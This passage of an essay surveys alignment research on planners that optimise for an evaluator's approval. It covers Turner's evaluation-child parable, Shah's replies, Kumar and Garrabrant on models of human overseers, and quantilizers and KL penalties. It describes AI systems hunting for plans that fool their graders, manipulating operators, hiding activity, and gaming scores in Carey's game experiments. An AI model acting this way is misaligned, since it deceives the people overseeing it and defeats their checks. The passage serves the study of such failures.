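*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) argues that a planner designed to get high scores will actively look for flawed plans that score well. In Armstrong's builderless version, the search comes across such plans because it looks everywhere. Turner imagines that people want an AI to produce diamonds. They build an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield, and they train the actor until its only aim is to find the plans with the highest grades. The actor then pursues diamonds only as a means to high grades, so it would seek out any plan that led the grader to a huge, mistaken estimate.

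Turner's claim is about what the finished system aims at. He distinguishes it from two things that readers confused with it, the use of grades in training and tampering with the grader. Developers can reward an AI whenever it touches a diamond without ending up with an AI that wants rewards, just as a teacher can use marks to get a pupil interested in history. The problem would also remain if tampering were impossible, as it would be if the grader were a hypothetical Albert Einstein who rated each plan after thinking about it for a while. Nobody could bribe or reprogram him, but the actor would still search for plans that he would overrate.

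Turner accepts that Demski's remedy for wireheading, which is to judge plans with the present evaluator, deals with tampering. But he argues that the agent would still search for plans that this evaluator misjudges. He considers a grader made of people with advanced assistance who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan. Among an astronomical number of possible plans, he expects at least one whose contents would impair all of these people and get them to write down an enormous number as its score.

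In his best-known illustration, a mother has a son who is misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which gives her *value-child*, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which gives her *evaluation-child*. At first the two boys act alike. As evaluation-child gets to know his mother better, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher, and that his model of her scores plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near the man. He studies a little less and hangs around the gym a little more. Once he is far more intelligent than she is, his conduct has nothing to do with schoolwork, because he has worked out how her judgement operates and found that an odd ritual with a blackboard makes his model of her return a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

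The mother did nothing wrong in choosing her standards, and the boy's model of her may be perfectly accurate. She might really favor plans that feature the gym teacher. The blackboard case is less clear. If scribbles wouldn't move a real mother, then the ten million comes from a fault in the boy's model, and a better model would remove it. The parable therefore mixes the two errors that make up M − U, and an accurate model would fix the blackboard case but not the gym teacher case.

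Turner doesn't think that choosing a simpler goal avoids the problem. Picking five flowers is easy to understand, but a planner that aims at someone's verdict on whether it picked five flowers can get a favourable verdict in ways that have nothing to do with flowers. He also objects to treating the problem as an ordinary case of Goodhart's law, because that suggests the designers nearly hit their target, and he thinks diamonds and evaluations of diamonds are not close at all. He expects plenty of diamonds if a person obsessed with either pink or white ones becomes superintelligent, but none if an AI obsessed with evaluations of diamonds does.

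He also objects to the design as engineering, because one part of the system works to fool another part, the grader, and the designers have to hope that the grader isn't fooled. He quotes a comparison with building a toaster and then installing a small refrigerator inside it to cool the toast. Even if the grader is never fooled, the designers have wasted effort on a conflict they didn't need to create.

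### When the menu is short

Turner argues that picking the highest-scoring plan is dangerous when people want a plan they could not have specified themselves and have to rely on an evaluation to recognise it. The danger does not arise with a grader that gives 1 to a particular way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else. There is nothing to exploit in that case, because the grader only checks whether a plan matches the one the designer wrote down.

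Turner makes a similar exception for approval-directed agents like Arthur, which searches over single actions. There are far fewer of these than there are plans. If Hugh rates only a handful of possible actions, Turner thinks the problem of inputs that fool Hugh should be "pretty tame", though he allows that the approach may have other faults. But if an action can be as complex as a three-paragraph description in English, he expects a smart agent to find descriptions that seriously mislead its overseer.

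A robot that can go left, right, forwards or backwards gives Hugh only four options to misjudge. Three paragraphs of text might run to 250 words, and if a writer had only ten sensible choices at each word, there would be 10²⁵⁰ different texts. If the transit planner submits finished networks with a written case for each, it clearly has far too many options to be safe. It is safer if it proposes one small change at a time from a fixed list, such as moving a stop or adding a bus to a route, and the board rates each change without a written case for it. Limiting the options this way protects Christiano's design better than a smarter Hugh would. But a long series of small changes, each acceptable, can still add up to a network that the board would have misjudged as a whole.

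### Caring about the thing itself

Turner thinks developers should build value-child instead. To show that such a mind is possible, he describes the boy's first morning at school with his new values. Some friends start talking about a video game. The boy predicts that if he stays, he will still be thinking about the game during maths and will learn less. He cares about learning, so the prediction counts against staying. He traces the expected distraction to the conversation, looks for a way out of it, and asks one of his friends about a homework problem as he starts to walk away.

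The boy predicts, compares options and picks one, so he does evaluate plans. But he never searches for the plan that he would rate as the most hard-working possible. Turner says the same of somebody who thinks of a few ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun. That person uses the evaluation to have fun, whereas a grader-optimiser would search for the plan that sounds most fun, whether or not carrying it out would be fun.

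Value-child can still make mistakes. An acquaintance suggested to Turner that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that he could make this kind of error, but insists that value-child doesn't want to make it. If the boy suspects that a line of thought will mislead him, his values give him a reason to drop it, whereas evaluation-child has a reason to pursue an argument that would wrongly impress his mother.

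### Whether an instilled goal is any safer

Rohin Shah, one of Bridgers's co-authors on amplified oversight, wrote the most substantial reply. He agreed that the argument is important for anyone who plans to search a large space of plans for the one with the highest predicted rating. But he rejected the conclusion that people should therefore use a different approach, because he thought the alternatives had the same problem in a different place. In nearly all the proposals he thought might help, information about what is good comes from people and then influences which plans are selected. If anything goes wrong between those two steps, the system will select strongly for something slightly different from what people wanted.

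Shah asked why the mother should expect to get value-child rather than "almost-value-child", who values doing difficult things that take hard work. That boy enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades get worse and worse. Similarly, someone training an AI to make diamonds might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward a plan that produced them, or might reward thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks. An AI trained on those thoughts would make diamonds for a while but later cover the universe in clear quartz.

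Turner answered that a goal doesn't have to be perfect. Somebody might have a strange value that takes over whenever they see a particular QR code, and still live much the same life they probably would have lived without it. He argued that a grader does have to be perfect, because the planner can find and use a single badly overrated plan among a vast number. Shah disagreed, because a grader can have errors as long as this particular planner can't exploit them. On whether goals must be perfect, the two were talking about different mistakes. A preference for pink diamonds or a QR-code quirk does little harm, while a preference for quartz ruins the outcome, and Turner's argument doesn't show that training will produce the harmless kind.

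Another commenter defended Turner by arguing that less has to go right with an AI that wants diamonds than with a grader-optimiser. To get diamonds from a grader-optimiser, developers need both an actor that aims at the grades and a grader that the actor can't fool. With an AI that wants diamonds, they only need to instil that aim, because the AI will then use its own intelligence to avoid being fooled about diamonds. Shah replied that to instil the right aim, people have to notice during training when the AI has produced a picture instead of a diamond, and for that they need much the same tools as they would need to build a good grader.

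There is still a difference in timing, which I take to be the best surviving point on Turner's side.

A grader used only to supervise training has to judge correctly the plans that the system comes up with during training. If the finished system searches for plans that the grader will approve, the grader has to judge correctly every plan the system will ever think of, including those it thinks of after becoming much more intelligent. Shah responded that an AI with its own goals isn't obviously safe to leave alone while it grows more intelligent either, and that a good grader would reject plans that made the AI smarter without improving the grader to match. That is reasonable, but it requires the grader to recognise such plans, which may be the ones it is worst at judging.

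Turner described the disagreement as one of degree. In his summary, both men thought it was hard to choose a direct goal that would lead to good results. He rated choosing a grader that would do so as "extremely hard" and listed Shah's view as "very hard". Shah's reply rebuts the claim that developers can avoid the problem by instilling goals. It doesn't make a search over modelled approval any safer, and Shah did not say that it did.

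### Whether the motive matters if a search does the choosing

Shah also questioned whether Turner's alternative was really a different kind of design. Turner had written a short program to show how a version of value-child that cares about diamonds would plan. The program starts with a plan, proposes a change, predicts the consequences, and keeps the change if the part of it that cares about diamonds responds more strongly. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary search for whatever gets the highest response from that part, which is what Turner had told people not to build.

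Turner answered that the two machines would think of different changes. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman rate plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because each has spent years learning about different things. Similarly, an AI that was rewarded for high grades in training would have learned a lot about the grader, so it would readily think of studying how the grader works. An AI that had learned to care about diamonds would mostly think about diamonds, and though it might think of a plan that fooled it, it would do so only by accident.

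Shah replied that, in that case, the safety of the design depends on how training went, which Turner had left out of the comparison. He seems to be right. In the transit example, suppose a program produces networks without any regard for the board, and a model of the board's approval picks the one with the highest predicted approval. Turner's argument then gives little reason to expect networks designed to fool the board. Armstrong's argument still applies, since the highest-scoring network out of ten million will tend to be one that the board overrates. If the program repeatedly revises its designs in response to the model's scores, it begins to learn what misleads the board, and both arguments apply.

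### Planning is useful, and a fooled scorer may be harmless

A commenter on Turner's first essay about the subject suspected him of avoiding the problem. The commenter argued that telling people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans would be fine if planning turned out to be useless, or if everyone could be persuaded to do without it. Otherwise, somebody has to work out how to get the benefits of planning without the dangers. Turner replied that he did not object to planning itself, and that he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks. He added that a value-child with bad values will kill you. The commenter is right on this point. Turner has shown that one way of using search is dangerous, but people who need plans that nobody has thought of will still want a way to find them.

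The commenter also distinguished two kinds of grader. If the grader is a person or a machine out in the world, a planner might get a better grade by doing something to it, which could be dangerous. If the grader is a calculation inside the planner, the planner can still find inputs that it grades too highly, but the commenter saw no reason why this should involve dangerous actions. Turner said that he had meant the second kind. He added that a grader is harder to protect when plans concern the open world, because a description of real life can play on a person's insecurities in a way that a position in a computer game probably can't.

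That addresses how easily the grader can be fooled, but not whether the result would be dangerous. Suppose a plan wins because a paragraph on page 40 has a hypnotic effect on the modelled board. The rest of the plan might be gibberish, in which case the city gets no buses and finds out at once, or it might describe an ordinary network, which the city then gets. A disaster requires a plan that is harmful as well as persuasive, and a search for persuasive plans doesn't select for harm in particular, though it does stop selecting against it. The most likely result for a bus network is therefore waste. Harm is more likely from a system whose plans can affect a great deal, because many ways of carrying out an ambitious plan hurt people unless somebody takes care to avoid it.

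### Refusing to judge, and fooling oneself

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objected to Turner's picture of people who think for 5,000 years and then fall for a plan anyway. He wrote that if he were the evaluator, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers before looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could judge the plan safely, he would return an error code without reading it. Turner replied that this procedure would get hacked unless it was perfectly robust.

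Turner's reply is too strong. A plan can't manipulate an evaluator who hasn't read it, and a planner gains nothing from a plan that is returned unopened. Dai's policy would also protect Hugh, and an exact model of Hugh would follow the same policy, so the protection carries over to modelled approval. But to get any plan at all, the evaluator must eventually open some, and he must choose which ones by criteria such as length, format or source. A strong search will then concentrate on plans that meet those criteria. Dai's answer reduces the number of ways to fool the evaluator, perhaps greatly, depending on what he achieves in the 4,999 years.

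Dai's other objection was that people, the one example of minds that hold their goals directly as value-child does, regularly fall for scams and join cults. Turner pointed out that in most of these cases someone else was trying to fool them. Dai thought many crazy religions and ideologies had come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and could then be expected to hit on dangerous ideas about as often. Turner said the example of religion had made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed, but that his original point stood.

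Turner is right that a planner that hunts for errors will find more of them than one that aims to avoid them. He called the problem an artefact of certain designs and hoped it would go away when the hunting stopped. It doesn't, because any mind that considers enough ideas and keeps the most appealing will keep some that appeal to it for bad reasons.

### What training was expected to produce

Turner's argument applies in full only to systems that care about the verdict itself (grader-optimisers). In 2022, Shah thought most AI systems in the near to medium term would probably have direct goals, even if people used graders to train them. Turner agreed, and said that people would thankfully not get grader-optimisers.

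*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR AI, predicts that a main system will be more likely to exploit a helper model, such as one that scores its outputs, if training optimises the helper's output or if the main system has become aware of its own situation. It predicts less exploitation if the main system pursues a goal that has little to do with the helper's output. The first condition applies to a model of human approval that scores plans inside a search.

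That expectation and the one Turner and Shah shared can both be right, because a system with a direct goal may still study its scorer as a means to that goal. An agent that spends hours working out how its test is marked may care about the score for its own sake, as evaluation-child would, or it may want a good score in order to achieve something else, like a student who studies how an entrance exam is marked because she wants to become a doctor.

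To tell the two motives apart, investigators would have to see whether the agent still seeks a high score when the score no longer helps it get anything else. The answer may make little difference to the transit board, because as long as high scores are useful to the planner, either motive gives it a reason to look for networks that the board overrates.

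## The case for sampling plans and checking them

A city that doesn't trust a planner's top-scoring network can ask for ten ordinary drafts and have its board read them. If the drafts come from a source with no information about the board, they are unlikely to contain anything designed to win it over. With only ten drafts to choose from, the board also has few chances to make a mistake that decides the outcome. Either protection can exist without the other, since a planner could tailor all ten drafts to the board or write ten million without knowing who will read them.

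### How much a pass is worth

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the value of human review depends on the source of the plans. Their example is a transit planner that designs networks for invented cities. Its operators have to check the designs with human judgement because they have no independent way to measure what people want. If the planner has learned about traffic but not about its reviewers, a design will look good to them only because it is good or by luck. A planner that also has a model of its reviewers can produce designs that suit them instead, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect trouble to the extent that this is easier than designing a good network.

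Suppose 30 in every 100 draft networks from a planner without a human model are sound. The board passes 90 per cent of sound drafts and 20 per cent of unsound ones, so it passes 27 sound drafts and 14 unsound ones. A pass therefore raises the chance that a draft is sound from 30 per cent to about 66 per cent. Now suppose the planner has a model of the board and learns to present unsound drafts so well that the board passes 80 per cent of them. The board then passes 27 sound drafts and 56 unsound ones, and a pass raises the chance only from 30 per cent to about 33 per cent.

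Kumar and Garrabrant describe the difference in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. When a planner has a human model, its designs share more information with the procedure people will use to check them, which makes the check less independent.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out the human model doesn't fully solve the problem. If the operators see a fault in a design, they will reject it, repair the planner and run it again. After enough rounds, they may be left with a planner whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this because it happens only when somebody debugs the system, whereas a planner that consults a human model selects for approval throughout its search. Twenty rounds of repairs select for approval much more weakly than a search through ten million designs.

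A source can also share the board's mistakes without modeling the board. A planner that imitates transport engineers may allow two minutes to change buses because the engineers it learned from always did, and the board may approve because its members read the same manuals. The board's approval is then weak evidence that two minutes is enough, even though the planner wasn't optimizing for approval. The independence argument covers faults that get into a plan because the board will miss them, but not mistakes that the board and the source share.

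### A check that can only pass

If the planner's model of the board is exact, and the planner submits only designs that the model passes, the board will pass every design it sees, including any unsound ones. The board's approval therefore doesn't change the chance that a network is sound. Charlie, the commenter who thought that an accurate prediction would make a committee meeting unnecessary, was right, but only because the meeting would add no information. That is a poor reason for confidence in the network.

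An exact model of the board is as good a judge as the board itself. Suppose the model reads drafts from the planner that has no information about people. It passes the same 27 sound drafts and 14 unsound ones that the board would have passed, so the city has the same 66 per cent chance of a sound network. The city loses only a second opinion, because a review by the board would just repeat the model's verdicts. The chance falls when the planner uses the model's verdicts to write its next drafts, or searches so many drafts that it finds the rare ones the board badly overrates.

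A later check is still useful if it is a different kind of check from the one the model predicts. A board that spends a week on a design may reject one that a board would pass after ten minutes, and timing buses at a stop gives a result that doesn't depend on the board's opinion. If the ordinary board repeats its usual review, it can catch the model's errors but not its own.

### Keeping people out of the model

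Kumar and Garrabrant have other reasons for caution about human models, most of which concern the consequences of ordinary programming mistakes. If a system intended for a limited task ends up pursuing some objective without limit, they would prefer an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles, to one closely connected to human preferences, because a misplaced minus sign in the latter could make the system seek what people most want to avoid. A malfunctioning system could also use a good psychological model to hide its activity or manipulate its operators. And if a system accurately represents human values and cares about them, outsiders can threaten those values to get what they want from it.

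Kumar and Garrabrant's remaining worries are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. Since people have aims, a system that predicts people well might also be more likely to contain a part with aims of its own. They think the increase in likelihood is small.

They don't claim that any of this is decisive, and they describe the difficulties fairly. If developers had a machine that could prove any theorem, or manufacture things with atomic precision, but knew nothing about people, it isn't obvious how they would use it to bring about a good future. Copying some aspects of human thinking may also be the best way to make an AI capable.

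An AI that plans bus networks can model the people who ride buses without modeling the board that approves its plans. To place stops well, it needs to predict when residents travel and how far they will walk. That information reveals little about which arguments persuade the board. The city could give the AI the ridership records and withhold the minutes of the board's meetings. This would not work for an AI that writes school curricula or political speeches, because that work depends mostly on knowing what people will accept.

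### Garrabrant and Shah on whether to try

In a conversation held in February 2021 and published that August, Garrabrant gave what he now considered his strongest reason for avoiding human models, which he said the earlier essay had left out. He thought that people overseeing an AI might learn to distinguish its thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans, but he saw no hope of telling whether it was modelling its overseers to serve them or to manipulate them. So overseers could perhaps enforce a rule against modelling people, but not a rule that allowed modelling and prohibited manipulation.

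Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, not on whether people supply its training feedback. A system that solves physics problems has little need to understand its trainers, while one that sells things has to understand its customers. He conceded that a system will learn more about people if they judge its reasoning as well as its output. He guessed that this might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, and add about 1 per cent in a sales or marketing system.

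Doing without such feedback is risky too. Developers would have to let something like evolution shape how the system reasons, and the result might think in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant accepted this, but he regarded the two risks as different in kind and was unsure which was greater. He wanted research on both because no existing approach satisfied him. Shah thought that a system without human models would be safer if it were somewhat smarter than people, but he would be much more frightened of one that was vastly smarter. If it had aims of its own, it might seek more resources and learn very quickly about the people who controlled them. He also thought that building AI with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as doing without human models.

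Steven Byrnes, who was in the audience, doubted that a system unable to deal with people could compete with other AI systems or do much to make them safe. Garrabrant had suggested that such a system might figure out how to scan brains. Byrnes found this suggestion helpful but not fully convincing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took a similar view to Garrabrant's a few days after the conversation, in comments on a draft by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He wanted, if possible, an AI that was better than humans at engineering but worse than them at modelling and manipulating people. He also warned that a method of supervising AI might work in tests only because the AI being tested could not yet model human psychology in detail, or because the tests involved little optimisation. So a board that has caught every flaw in a simple planner's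 drafts may still miss flaws in the drafts of a planner that has learned how boards think.

Garrabrant and Shah mostly disagreed about which research deserved effort, but they agreed that checking is easier when the system has not modelled the checker. Shah even favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

### Planners that learned from human text

Whether a planner can lack a model of humans depends a good deal on what it was trained on. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop such a model than one trained on human-made text and video. They add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers.

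A language model learns by predicting text, much of which consists of people judging things, in reviews, complaints, referee reports and records of public meetings. To predict how a complaint continues, the model has to learn something about what people complain about. Cho and Wu relied on this when they had a language model write the criticisms and votes of simulated residents. An audience member at the 2021 conversation made the same point about GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, which would write as almost any kind of person the prompt described. These imitations may be inaccurate, but a planner built on a language model has some model of its readers, whether or not its developers wanted one.

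Developers have more control over whether anything rewards the planner for using this knowledge. A language model that only imitates engineers' reports will also imitate their salesmanship, because engineers write reports to get networks approved, but the board has years of experience with that amount of salesmanship. If developers then train the model on the board's votes, they also select for anything else that happens to win this board's approval. A ban on all modelling of people would rule out language models, so a city that uses them can make its source of plans more independent of the board, but not completely independent.

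### Stopping before the top

The other protection is to select less, which Armstrong proposed for siren and marketing worlds. His simplest suggestion was to choose at random among the worlds that people would judge "really great", or merely "pretty cool". This is a form of *satisficing*, which means settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. Worlds that look as good as possible to inspectors are rare, so a random choice will nearly always avoid them.

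He also considered drawing a limited number of worlds and taking the one that people rate highest. A thousand random worlds are very unlikely to include one that fools the inspectors, but also very unlikely to include a good one, and he guessed that finding good ones would take at least a trillion draws. In the comments he gave an example in which one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive. With 10¹⁰² draws, there will be about a hundred acceptable worlds, and the chance of a deceptive one is about 1 in 10¹⁸. With 10¹²⁰ draws, the chance of at least one deceptive world is about 63 per cent, and people will rate it highest.

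A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable world drawn, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. The method doesn't require knowing in advance how many worlds to draw. In his example, the first world to pass has only about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being deceptive, however long it takes to find.

Armstrong's last proposal was to restrict the choices. If people identify 25 yes-or-no decisions that matter, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.6 million. Since people chose the decisions for their importance, these combinations are much more likely to include a good one than the same number of random worlds. For the transit board, the decisions might include whether to run a tram along the high street and whether to stop the buses at midnight. None of the combinations contains a hypnotic paragraph, because nobody offered one as an option. But 33 million combinations are still enough that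 the highest rating could be partly due to the board's mistakes. Armstrong also called it absolutely crucial that none of the options should itself optimise for approval. This condition could easily fail, since one of his own examples was choosing which of 25 AIs to switch on.

Another commenter objected that Armstrong had not shown why the top-rated world should be worse than a random acceptable one. If ratings and true quality are unrelated among acceptable worlds, the top-rated world should be as good as the others on average. The commenter is right that the argument needs a further assumption, and suggested that a random draw favouring plausible worlds will favour worlds that people would work to bring about, and so bring in human values that the rating leaves out. If Armstrong was relying on this, much of the safety comes from where the plans originate, and stopping early only preserves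 that safety.

### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, designed a form of limited selection that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her design, the *quantilizer*, with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a source of plans such as the things people might ordinarily do. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the source produces it. If q is 1, it imitates the source. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser, although it can still choose only plans that the source might have produced.

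Let D(a) be the probability that the source produces plan a, and let c(a) be the plan's hidden cost, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. Assume that c(a) is never negative. The plans that the quantilizer keeps make up a fraction q of the source's output, so their probabilities have to be divided by q to add up to 1. Every other plan gets a probability of 0. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a, then

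Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all plans:

expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected cost of a plan sampled directly from the source, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that.

Suppose that one in every thousand drafts by human engineers would bankrupt the transport authority. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of drafts has at most a 1 per cent chance of picking a ruinous draft, and one that keeps the top hundredth has at most a 10 per cent chance. For one that keeps only the top thousandth, the limit is 100 per cent. These limits hold however bad the scoring rule is, even if somebody who wanted the authority to fail wrote it.

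*Explained simply quantilizers* recommends a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to draw N plans and take the best. A similar bound applies, because a plan can win only if it is among the N drawn, which has probability at most N times D(a). If a board picks one of ten drafts, the expected hidden harm is therefore at most ten times that of taking a single draft unread. If the board instead takes the first acceptable draft, and would accept a fraction p of all drafts, each acceptable draft has a probability D(a)/p of being chosen, so the expected harm is at most 1/p times that of a single unread draft. A board that accepts one draft in a thousand therefore has a guarantee no better than that of a quantilizer that samples from the top thousandth, even if the board never compares two drafts.

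These calculations are the same whoever does the scoring. A human model that picks one of ten drafts has the same guarantee as a board that picks one of ten. Limited selection is therefore a reason to avoid long searches, but it gives no reason to prefer a person to an accurate model. Only the independence argument is about the human model itself, and it covers what happens when a planner has access to one.

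Taylor also proved that this guarantee is the best possible when all we know about the hidden harm is that it is small on average for plans from the source. Any method that makes some plan much more likely than the source does will do very badly if the hidden harm is in that plan. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that this rules out some natural compromises, such as maximising a mixture of the score and how human a plan looks. An agent that does this will still settle on one plan, and if there are so many possible plans that the source gives each a negligible probability, the agent's expected harm has no limit.

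### Where the guarantee fails

The bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative, meaning that plans have no hidden benefits. Suppose that, in ways the score misses, 1% of engineers' drafts would cost the city a billion and another 1% would save it a billion. The average hidden cost of a draft is then zero, so the bound for a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth is ten times that, also zero. But if all the ruinous drafts score in the top tenth and none of the money-saving ones do, the quantilizer will pick a ruinous draft one time in ten, and its expected hidden cost will be 100 million.

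Carey (2019) analysed such cases in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. If no plan can have a hidden benefit larger than b, the guarantee still holds but weakens by b(1/q − 1). If hidden benefits and hidden losses can both be any size, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or straightforward maximisation gives the best guarantee.

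Carey thinks only imitation is safe for a fully general, autonomous AI, since its actions could have enormous unforeseen effects, good or bad. A bus network is closer to Taylor's case. A bad network can ruin a transport authority, but it is hard to imagine one so unexpectedly good that the average value of the engineers' plans depended on it.

The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many choices in a row. If a planner builds a network through twenty changes and picks each from the top tenth of what an engineer might do next, each change can be up to ten times as likely as it would be from an engineer, and the whole sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely. Small steps from a fixed list make it harder to fool Hugh about any one of them, but here they remove nearly all the protection. The planner can avoid this by sampling complete networks and selecting only once.

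Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple computer games where a system could score well without doing what was intended. In one, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finishing line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game where a player could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. When systems simply maximised the score, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

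The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing (901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball) and imitated only those with the highest scores. They did better than the maximisers in all three games. With the robot, imitating the top 1 per cent of recordings gave much better results than imitating all of them, but keeping a larger fraction made little difference. With the car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than a system that imitated all the recordings, even though pinball was the only game in which Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee is for an ideal quantilizer, whereas these were neural networks trained to approximate one from a limited number of recordings. The experiments are small, but they suggest that most of the safety came from imitating people, and that selecting high-scoring recordings helped only in the robot game,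 where the score was informative about good human play.

### Where the drafts come from

All of these bounds are multiples of the expected cost of the source. Shah's reply to Turner, that the safety of a design depends on how training went, also applies to a shortlist, whose safety depends on what produced the drafts. If one in five of the source's drafts would bankrupt the authority, a board that reads ten drafts should expect about two of them to be ruinous. And if the source is a planner that has already searched ten million networks for the board's approval, reading only ten of its outputs gives no protection, because the board also has to count the selection that took place before the drafts arrived.

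People also change what they produce when they know how somebody will select from it. In the discussion under Carey's essay, a commenter compared quantilizing to pass/fail grading of teachers. If a teacher's bonus depends only on reaching a modest threshold, good teachers can reach it honestly without teaching to the test, although bad teachers still need to. Someone replied that the comparison was fair but that nothing guarantees a limit on cheating if every teacher exploits the measure as far as possible. Taylor's bound assumes a source that stays the same whatever the selector does, but consultants who submit drafts to a transit board change their drafts when they know how the board will choose.

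Using a model that imitates people as the source of plans avoids this difficulty, because the model doesn't respond to the selector unless someone trains it to. But a very accurate imitation might predict with near certainty which plan a particular engineer would write, leaving only one plan to choose from. A commenter raised this problem with Taylor's supporters. The person who replied admitted to having no great answer, but suggested that people don't write most of their possible plans because they never thought of them, not because they rejected them. A developer could therefore vary what the imagined engineer thinks of first. But the variety would then come from the developer's choice of starting points, so the engineer's actual record would no longer guarantee that the plans were safe.

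Developers of language models already use a relative of this method. They train a system to score well but subtract a penalty when it departs from a base model that has only learned to predict text. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which is

Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/D(a)),

where P(a) is the probability that the trained system picks plan a. It is zero if the system behaves exactly like the base model, and infinite if the system might do something that the base model never would.

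A quantilizer limits how much more likely each plan can become, whereas a KL penalty limits only an average across plans. If the source writes a ruinous plan once in a million drafts, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1/500 of drafts will pick that plan at most once in 2,000 times. A system with the same KL divergence from the source, about 6.2 nats, could pick it half the time if the plan scored well enough.

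Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe another problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The base model is only a learned imitation of the people its developers trust. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful learner can't be sure what those people would do, so it gives some probability to many actions, including ones they would never take. An agent seeking reward can then take such an action and incur only a modest penalty. Suppose that no real engineer would ever close every bus stop near a hospital. Measured against real engineers, a plan to do so would carry an infinite penalty. But if an imitation that has never seen a city like this one gives the plan a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty, measured as KL divergence, is at most about 6.9, even if the agent always chooses the plan. Cohen and colleagues conclude that staying close to the imitation is not a reliable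 way to control an advanced agent.

Their result concerns KL penalties, but quantilizers depend on the same imitation. If the imitation proposes something dangerous in one draft out of a thousand, the quantilizer's bound on risk is calculated from that rate, even if the real engineers never propose anything dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of assigning probability to actions the person would never take. In the transit case, it would stop and ask an engineer what to do about the hospital. This takes some of the human time that a model was supposed to save, but much less than reading every draft. The proposal is theoretical, and it depends on the imitator detecting when it is uncertain.

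Building a true quantilizer is not straightforward either. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train one is an open problem. It is easy to sample ten drafts but hard to get a source whose dangers somebody has measured.

### What a short search gives up

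A shortlist is unlikely to contain a plan that the source almost never writes. If one draft in a million would solve the city's transport problem, ten drafts have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. The city would have to draw about a million drafts to have a reasonable chance, and the bound would allow a million times the source's expected harm. This is worth doing only if ruinous drafts are far rarer than one in a million. More generally, selecting from a source is both safe and useful only if the source produces excellent plans much more often than disastrous ones. That may well be true for bus networks, but for problems that nobody has ever solved, people's ordinary attempts might include no solution and several plans that would make things worse.

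A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of plans does little searching. It performs roughly like a perfect optimiser that can choose only among strategies it can describe in log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 20 bits if it keeps the top one in a million. One critic calculated this limit and dismissed quantilizers because of it, but for anyone worried about strong searches, the limit is the purpose of the design. A small amount of search can also be valuable if the plans come from a good source. For example, choosing the best of a million competent engineering drafts would improve most cities' buses.

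Imitating people limits a system in a similar way. The only reason one forum commenter saw to build an approval-directed agent instead of a system that simply imitates people was that imitating someone's behaviour may be harder than doing the same task in a quite different way. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without reproducing the grandmaster's thinking. If a planner can find better networks by methods that no engineer would use, a system that drafts plans as engineers do will miss those networks, and somebody else may find them.

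Pressure from rivals is a particular problem when approval decides who wins. Suppose two firms compete to design the network. One draws ten drafts from a model of good engineering and submits the best. The other uses an accurate model of the board to score ten million designs and submits the one with the highest score. The board will probably prefer the second firm's network, for some good reasons and some bad ones, and the careful firm will lose the contract. The city could forbid long searches in its rules for bidders, but it couldn't tell from the drawings how many designs a firm had discarded.

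## How the result changes as the search gets stronger

An exact model of the transit board picks the same network plan as the board from any given list, but in practice the model rates a much longer list. At one minute per plan, the board would need about eight years of full-time work to rate a million plans and about eight thousand years to rate a billion, whereas a model could rate either number with enough hardware. Whether replacing the board is dangerous therefore depends on how the winning plan changes as the list grows.

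### A worked example

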